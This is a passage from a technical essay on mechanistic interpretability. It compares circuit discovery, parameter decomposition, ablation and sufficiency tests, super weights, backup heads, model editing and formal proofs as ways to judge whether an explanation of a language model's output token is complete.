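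The circuits also differed in how well they worked. In the four larger Pythia models, every circuit kept at least 80% of the full model's accuracy on its own band. Many of Mahale's circuits barely worked, with accuracy as low as 51% at the smallest sizes. If the score only compares the two names, 51% is close to chance, and two circuits performing at chance will disagree whatever mechanism the model uses.

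The two studies' measurements therefore conflict less than their conclusions. Bayat Makou and colleagues have better evidence for interchangeable circuits, because they moved circuits and activations between conditions, but they used one main method on a simple task. Mahale shows that a wider range of methods gives unstable descriptions, but doesn't show that the accurate circuits among them compute different things. Both studied connections between components across many prompts, so neither directly shows how many sets of weights could explain one token.

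### Would a stricter test leave one answer?

One reply to the sceptic is to require robust sufficiency. This rules out many of the competing answers, including unit 1 alone and unit 2 alone in the original four-unit network, but it doesn't always leave exactly one. If the network had no unit 3, A would lead by 10. Keeping unit 1 would guarantee A a margin of at least 6, and keeping unit 2 would guarantee at least 4, whatever happened to the rest. Each of these two units would therefore be robustly sufficient for A, and they share no weights.

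Requiring the exact margin of 10 makes both units part of the answer again, but exactness doesn't settle the question in every network. Suppose a later part of the model adds two signals of 1 and caps the total at 1. Keeping either signal preserves the output exactly, even if the other disappears. There are then two smallest robustly sufficient sets, and the definition gives no reason to prefer either.

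The correct answer seems to be that either signal is enough, which describes the network more fully than either set does. Reporting only what the sets have in common would leave nothing here. The Pythia circuits show a similar loss. In the largest model, connections common to all five conditions gave only 14% of the full circuits' accuracy, while those found in at least three conditions gave nearly all of it. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend running the discovery method several times and keeping the connections that most runs select.

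A third reply, which Méloux and colleagues discuss, is to judge explanations by whether they help people predict and control the model. Physicists, for example, use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. This standard is reasonable, but it doesn't make every sufficient set acceptable. Someone who believed that the first signal alone produced the output would wrongly predict that removing it would change the output. By this standard too, the answer that mentions both signals is better.

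### Do decompositions repeat?

The same question arises for parameter decomposition, since a matrix can be split into rank-one pieces in infinitely many ways. The earlier example split the matrix with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3) into a piece with rows (2, 2) and (2, 2) and another with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Splitting it by columns instead gives a piece with rows (3, 0) and (1, 0) and another with rows (0, 1) and (0, 3).

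| Input | Pieces needed, first split | Pieces needed, split by columns |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) or (1, −1) | 1 | 2 |
| (1, 0) or (0, 1) | 2 | 1 |

Minimality favours the first split if the training text mostly produces activations like those in the top row, and the second if it mostly produces activations like those in the bottom row. The answer can then be definite, but it depends on the text as well as the weights, so two people who decompose the same model on different text may find different pieces and both be correct.

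If most inputs need the whole matrix, minimality may not favour one way of splitting it over another. For example, an identity matrix, which outputs its input unchanged, can be split into pieces along any set of perpendicular directions. Bushnaq and colleagues found that SPD worked better than APD on toy networks, one of which contained such a matrix. Grouping subcomponents afterwards helps in these cases, because the sum of a group can be well defined even if the individual subcomponents aren't.

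The result also depends on the method's settings. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that faithfulness, minimality and simplicity can conflict, so the analyst has to choose how much weight the loss gives each. SPD appears to be less sensitive to its settings than APD, but the evidence comes from toy networks whose mechanisms the researchers already knew.

The evidence for the four-layer language model is mixed. The number of subcomponents in use is stable, which is encouraging, but the subcomponents from one VPD run did not closely resemble those from another. The 150 subcomponents behind "her" could therefore be one of several workable sets. The pathway that carries femaleness from "princess" would be more convincing if separate runs found pathways that read similar directions and had the same effect when removed.

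## How to tell whether an explanation is complete

A decomposition can give stable results when repeated and still leave something out. Researchers use several tests to check for omissions, but they disagree about which ones an explanation has to pass.

### Removing one part at a time

The simplest test checks whether each part on the list is necessary for the output. In the four-unit network, removing either unit 1 or unit 2 makes the network emit B. Removing unit 3 strengthens A, which shows that unit 3 works against A. Removing unit 4 has no effect, so the test excludes it.

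Showing that a part is necessary doesn't show that it has much to do with the token, though. *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that removing a single weight can destroy a model's ability to write text. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose about a thousandfold. Llama-7B has one such weight, in an early MLP layer, according to Apple's summary of the research, *The Super Weight*. Removing thousands of other unusually large weights, some of them larger than this one, did only slight damage.

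The super weight produces a very large activation, which the residual stream carries through the later layers at the same size and position whatever the prompt. The weight mainly lowers the probability of very common words such as "the". Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, ran 1,000 passages through a model with about a billion parameters and found that the same nine weights produced the largest spikes on every passage. They also confirmed the collapse in five models where Yu and colleagues had located the weights. In five other models, they chose the largest weights instead, and removing those had no measurable effect. They conclude that the collapse isn't universal, but they may have picked the wrong weights in those models.

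A super weight is necessary for almost every sensible token its model produces, so it passes a test of necessity each time but explains very little about any one token. It might help explain why a model wrote "crown" instead of "the", but it can't explain why the model wrote "her" instead of "his".

### When other parts make up for the loss

The test can also miss parts that matter, because later layers may compensate for a removal. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that when they disabled one attention layer, another partly compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a technique that encourages backups by switching off random units during training. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports the effect across model sizes and families, though the repair is usually incomplete.

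*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from GPT-2 small, on the task with Mary and John. Three attention heads normally write the correct name, which has a margin of 2.57 over the other name. Removing all three lowers that margin by only 0.28, because eight backup heads take over. The effect of removing both groups together is 1.9 times the sum of the effects of removing each group alone.

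To find backups, Gong and colleagues measure each head's effect before and after removing the three main heads, and look for heads whose effect grew. The earlier example of two signals with a capped total shows why this works. Removing the second signal from the intact network changes nothing, but removing it after removing the first lowers the output by 1. In GPT-2 small, the method ranked a known backup above some other head 94% of the time. The best method that used only the intact model did so 67% of the time.

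It's less clear whether backups belong in an explanation of the original token. Gong and colleagues describe them as dormant until something removes the main heads. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the parts which seem to compensate were active all along and working against the part that was removed. They studied four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters that had to judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for just over half of the verdict's strength. Instead of deleting these neurons, Ahmad and colleagues changed the strength of their signal in steps and measured what each later part contributed to the verdict:

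contribution = own + γ × λ

The dose λ is 1 in the normal model, 0 when the neurons no longer distinguish true statements from false ones, and −1 when their signal is reversed. If a later part has an own value of 1 and a γ of −3, it contributes −2 at a dose of 1, 1 at a dose of 0, and 4 at a dose of −1. Someone who compared only the first two cases might think the part had changed its behavior to compensate for the damage, but its contribution equals its own value plus γλ in all three.

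Of 81 later parts, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those opposed the main neurons. Lines fitted to three doses also predicted the contributions at two intermediate doses fairly well. This is good evidence against a sudden switch, at least on this task. But the researchers had chosen parts whose weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, and the straight line holds only within the signal's normal range. On the Mary and John task, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the rule.

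The disagreement affects which weights go on the list. A part that opposes the token in the normal run is like unit 3, and an explanation of the exact margin has to include it. A backup that really is dormant is more like unit 4, which contributes nothing until the situation changes.

### Keeping only the listed parts

A sufficiency test keeps the listed parts and removes everything else. It rules out a list that is too short to produce the token, but the result depends on what replaces the removed activations, usually zeros, averages over many texts, or values from a different prompt.

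These replacements can differ greatly. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false counterpart. Setting the activation to 2 removes the distinction, and setting it to 1 reverses the distinction. Setting it to zero goes well past reversal, to a dose of −2 on the scale that Ahmad and colleagues use. If the two activations were 1 and −1, zero would remove the distinction exactly.

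*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) showed that the Mary and John circuit's score depends heavily on how the rest of the model is removed. The circuit's discoverers had reported that it recovered 87% of the full model's margin, but other reasonable methods of removal gave scores above 100% or below zero. Miller and colleagues argue that the choice of method partly determines what the circuit has to explain. In one of their examples, a tiny transformer calculates what fraction of the characters so far are the letter x. One of its attention heads needs information about position, which is the same for every input. The connection that carries this information seems necessary when it is zeroed, because the model breaks. But it seems irrelevant when its values are replaced with those from another input, because the position information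 stays intact.

Gao and colleagues had a similar problem with their sparse models. Swapping in activations from a paired prompt gave good scores but unsatisfying circuits, because the test can't detect a part with the same activation on both prompts. Partly for this reason, they used average activations instead, but they still describe their circuits as "by no means maximally faithful".

Work published in 2026 suggests that the problem persists. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared pairs of circuits of the same size, found by the same method, to test whether the circuit that matched the model better in validation also did better on new prompts. On one benchmark, the validation score was higher for the worse circuit in 8.4% of cases when removed activations were replaced with values from other prompts, and in 51.9%, about chance, when they were replaced with zeros. Because a single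 score can mislead, *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, reports six separate tests, including whether a circuit can be found again from a fresh sample and whether its score survives paraphrasing. These tests are more informative together, but researchers still have to decide what to do when they disagree.

An explanation can also score well without explaining what the model did. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) tested the Mary and John circuit separately on prompts that GPT-2 small gets right and prompts it gets wrong. The table shows the results for the original circuit of 26 heads.

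| Replacement for the removed activations | Margin recovered | Same name as the model when it is right | Same name as the model when it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averages | 96% | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| Values from another prompt | 64% | 91.2% | 40.6% |
| Constants trained to match the full model | 91% | about 100% | 10.0% |

There are only two possible names, so random guessing would reproduce half of the model's errors. The circuit reproduces fewer because it usually gives the right name when the model doesn't. It therefore describes a way to do the task, but on these prompts it explains a token the model didn't produce. The errors tend to have small margins and so are easier to disturb, but the gap remained when Zhang and colleagues compared right and wrong answers with similar margins.

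### Calculating the output from the explanation

In a sufficiency test, the model still does the calculation, but Bushnaq and colleagues want a full explanation to be an algorithm that produces the output by itself. They call this a computational graph and contrast it with the attribution graphs they drew for "her" and the closing bracket, which show how strongly one part influenced another. They describe their own explanations as incomplete by this standard.

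For the four-unit network on an input of 2, an attribution graph has four links to the margin, with strengths of 6, 4, −8 and 0. If the input changes to −2, someone who has only these numbers might reverse their signs and predict a margin of −2. The computational graph is the formula

margin = 3 ReLU(x) + ReLU(2x) − 4 ReLU(x) + 5 ReLU(−x)

which gives the correct answer of 10. The attribution graph doesn't contain the ReLU functions, so it can't show that the first three units switch off and the fourth switches on.

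Nonlinear functions are harder to describe when several subcomponents feed the same hidden unit. Their effects can't be worked out separately, as with the earlier ReLU that received both +3 and −2, so an explanation needs a rule for the combination. In a preliminary study, Bushnaq and colleagues found that the interactions in their model may be simpler than the worst case. They suspect this is because their training method requires subcomponents to be independently removable, which would be difficult if they interacted heavily. They call the evidence far from definitive.

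Transcoder graphs pass the recomputation test on the prompt they describe, but partly because their error terms add back whatever the transcoders miss. A graph with a single node labelled "everything else" would also give the correct logit. Recomputation is therefore a serious test only if we limit how much of the calculation can remain unlabelled.

### The unexplained remainder

A large remainder is clearly a problem, as in the transcoder graph discussed earlier, where 39% of the influence on the token didn't trace back to the prompt. But a small average remainder can be a problem too. Zhang and colleagues found that a circuit that recovered 96% of the average margin failed to reproduce most of the model's errors. They then searched 3,574 possible additions, each an attention head at a particular kind of position, and restored 63. On new prompts, this raised the share of errors the circuit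 reproduced from 14.2% to 75.1%, while its agreement with the model's correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points.

The restored heads also helped explain particular mistakes. In one case they changed the name-copying heads' queries so that the circuit output "Courtney" instead of "Sara", as the full model had. Simply biasing the circuit towards the wrong name didn't work as well. Only 225 of the 26,000 new prompts produced errors, so these heads would barely affect an average over all the prompts.

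For a single token, it makes more sense to compare the remainder with the margin by which the token won. If the margin was 2 and the unexplained parts could change it by 0.5, the explanation accounts for the choice but not for the exact score. If they could change the margin by 3, the explanation accounts for neither. Even with a remainder of zero, the explanation could be missing contributors, because one of two redundant parts can reproduce the output alone. Bayat Makou and colleagues make the same point about small circuits.

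Omitted matrices are harder to detect than error terms. For example, VPD leaves out the vocabulary table, which stays at full strength whenever the researchers remove subcomponents. None of the reconstruction losses penalizes failing to explain it. A reader has to compare the list of decomposed matrices with the model's design to notice the gap.

### Predicting what an edit will do

Someone who knows which weights produced a token should be able to predict how changing them would affect it. Bushnaq and colleagues tried this by making their model complete every emoticon as a surprised face, with the letter "o" as the mouth. They couldn't simply change how the model treats a colon, because the punctuation marks in emoticons also occur in many other contexts.

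They found six subcomponents in the third layer's MLP that respond mainly to the first character of an emoticon, and picked one. They kept its read direction V and replaced its write direction U:

W′ = W − (U + αû)Vᵀ

Here û is the unit vector in the direction of the unembedding row for "o", and α sets the strength of the edit. The edit needs a minus sign because this subcomponent's reading is negative on emoticons. For example, if the reading is −2 and α is 3, the edited subcomponent adds 6û to the stream, which favours "o".

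The edit was compared with LoRA adapters applied to the same matrix. These adapters are small low-rank changes learned from examples. Adapters trained on 10 examples had smaller side effects than the edit on the 20 tokens either side of an emoticon, but larger ones on the rest of the data. Adapters trained on 947 examples did better on both measures.

The edit did what the explanation predicted without any training on examples of the new behaviour, which suggests that the read direction does pick out emoticons. But Bushnaq and colleagues say they cherry-picked the task because the model had subcomponents devoted to it. The explanation also didn't predict the edit's side effects. The researchers suspect that some of these came from the layer between the edit and the output, which they ignored when choosing the write direction.

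Losing to a trained adapter doesn't show that the explanation was wrong, since training can use anything that happens to work. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) raised a similar question about facts by studying causal tracing. This method damages the part of a prompt that names the subject, then restores activations at one place at a time to see which restorations bring back the right answer. The layers it identified gave almost no indication of which MLP layer would be best to edit when replacing a fact.

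One reply is that causal tracing targets the wrong mechanism. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) separated the components that look up a fact from those that only help to output it. Edits confined to the lookup components held up better when the researchers changed the format of the question or tried to retrain the model on the old fact, which suggests that finding the right mechanism helps. But *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) showed that carefully optimised edits to randomly chosen attention heads could change a behaviour as effectively as training the whole model. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the behaviour was located in the edited components.

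Super weights show that a weight can be necessary and still be a poor one to change. Subramanian and colleagues trained only the largest weights of OLMo-1B, between 100 and 8,192 of them, on four-choice science questions. Accuracy fell from 61% to about 25%, the level of random guessing. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same kind of matrix instead raised accuracy from 61% to 64%.

It seems fairer to choose an edit in advance and check whether an explanation predicts all of the edit's effects, including the unwanted ones, than to require the explanation to beat the best available training method, which is a different goal.

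### Proving that the explanation holds

The tests described so far use samples of inputs and removals, but a proof can cover every case. For the four-unit network, the formula proves that A wins on every positive input. The range of margins calculated earlier also proves that units 1 and 2 guarantee A however much units 3 and 4 are weakened. For VPD's subcomponents, researchers can only search for a combination of removals that changes the result.

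In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to output the largest number in a list, then used computers to prove a minimum level of accuracy. Running a model on every possible list always gives such a proof, but this soon takes a lot of computation. There are about 16.8 million lists of four numbers with 64 possible values each, and every extra number multiplies the total by 64. An explanation of how the model works can reduce the computation. For instance, if attention always favours the larger of two numbers, one can check that fact on 4,096 pairs.

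Gross and colleagues compared 102 ways of constructing proofs. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and a more accurate understanding gave tighter guarantees. Proofs are therefore an attractive test of an explanation, because a vague or mistaken one would lead to a weak guarantee.

The main obstacle was the accumulation of small errors with no recognisable structure. Like the small contributions that an adversary can line up against a token, these errors would normally mostly cancel, but a proof has to allow for all of them adding up in the same direction. A better explanation of the errors would tighten the bound but also lengthen the proof. The models in this study were far smaller and simpler than any useful language model, for which a similarly tight proof would presumably be much longer.

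A proof is worthwhile when it covers many cases, such as every rewording of a prompt or every way of weakening the weights the explanation doesn't list. A proof about one token on one fixed prompt is of little use, since running the model shows what it outputs.

### Explanations that people can follow

A complete record of the arithmetic in a forward pass does well on nearly all these tests. It gives the exact output, leaves no remainder, and lets anyone calculate the effect of an edit. For the model that Bushnaq and colleagues studied, the record would contain roughly 67 million multiplications at the final position alone. Working through them at one per second would take a person more than two years and would not explain why the model produced "her".

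Shortness must therefore be one of the criteria, but its value depends on what is being shortened. VPD looks for a short list of parameters. Bushnaq and colleagues admit that this is only a stand-in for a short description of the computation, which is what they want.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that philosophers of science have worked on this problem in other subjects. They usually hold that a mechanistic explanation identifies parts and activities and shows how their organisation produces the phenomenon. It can do so at several levels. A biologist may treat the firing of a neuron as a single step or explain it by the opening and closing of ion channels, and neither description is the only real one. The paper suggests judging a decomposition by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention for a particular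 purpose.

In *Are More Details Better?* (2020), Craver and Kaplan offer a stricter standard for completeness than personal taste. They hold that an explanation is complete when it includes everything relevant to the difference between what happened and a stated alternative, and that irrelevant details don't improve it. The arithmetic record fails this standard because it doesn't separate the relevant multiplications from the rest.

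The alternative also determines which facts are relevant. *Contrastive Explanation* (Lipton, 1990) discusses a medical example. Syphilis can lead to paresis, a form of paralysis, but most people with syphilis never develop it. Jones's syphilis explains why he developed paresis and Smith, who never had syphilis, didn't, but it doesn't explain very well why Jones developed it when most other people with syphilis didn't.

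The same approach shortens the answer for the princess prompt. To explain why the model wrote "her" there and "his" for the prince, one can start with the 55 of the princess prompt's 150 subcomponents that are not in the prince set. The shared subcomponents may still matter, since their activations can differ between the two prompts. Explaining why the model wrote a pronoun at all would require including many of them.

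An explanation that covers only the contrast between two cases leaves out parameters that work the same way in both. These include any super weight, even though damaging it would ruin both outputs. This omission is acceptable when explaining a past token, but less so when deciding whether the model will keep working after someone edits it.

### Where the explanation can stop

An explanation in terms of weights takes their values as given. Explaining why unit 3's write weight is −4, for instance, would require an account of training, including the training text, the order in which the model processed it and the random values the weights started from.

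*Training Process Transparency through Gradient Interpretability* describes an attempt to answer this sort of question for a language model with 12.2 million parameters. The experimenters recorded how much each training example changed each weight outside the vocabulary tables. These records took up about 882 gigabytes. They then looked for words that were unusually common in the examples that caused the largest changes.

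For one neuron in the last layer, the words that the training examples pointed to included "war". The experimenters checked this by removing the neuron and looking at the 232 places where the model predicted "war" before or after the removal. The prediction changed in 56% of them, typically from another word to "war", so the neuron seems to have been suppressing that word. They could not identify this role from the neuron's activations. The method did much worse in the first layer, where removing one neuron changed predictions involving 330 different words, only eight of which the training examples had pointed to.

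Training records can help people work out what some weights do, but an explanation of a token can be complete without them. The arithmetic that produced the token uses the weights' values at the time, however the model learned them. Two models with identical weights would give the same logits for the same input, apart from rounding, even if they were trained on different text.

### The four views against the criteria

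| Test | Shares of the logit | Smallest sufficient set | Feature graph | Sparse model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Useful for ranking parts, poor at predicting the size of the loss | Built into the method, though redundant parts cause trouble | Predicts the effect of removing a feature fairly well over short distances | Removing a circuit's nodes severely damages the task |
| Sufficiency | Parts with the largest shares rarely produce the token alone | Holds for random removal, fails against a strong adversary | Holds only with error terms | Holds with averages, much harder with values from real text |
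| Recomputation | Gives the correct sum for one run | Requires running the model | Works for one prompt, with attention and errors fixed | Possible by hand for the simplest circuits, given the constants from removed nodes |
| Remainder | None in the sum, but fixed divisors and attention hide some effects | Vocabulary table and many small effects | Error terms and the original MLP weights | Constants from removed nodes |
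| Predicting edits | Unreliable | One successful edit, with unpredicted side effects | Predicts changes to features better than changes to weights | Predicted mistakes on new prompts, with little testing of edits |
| Guarantees | Exact sum for one run only | None beyond toy examples | None | None so far |
| Intelligibility | Short only if opposing shares cancel | Six parts are readable, 150 are not yet | Good labels, but needs heavy pruning | Very good for the simplest circuits |
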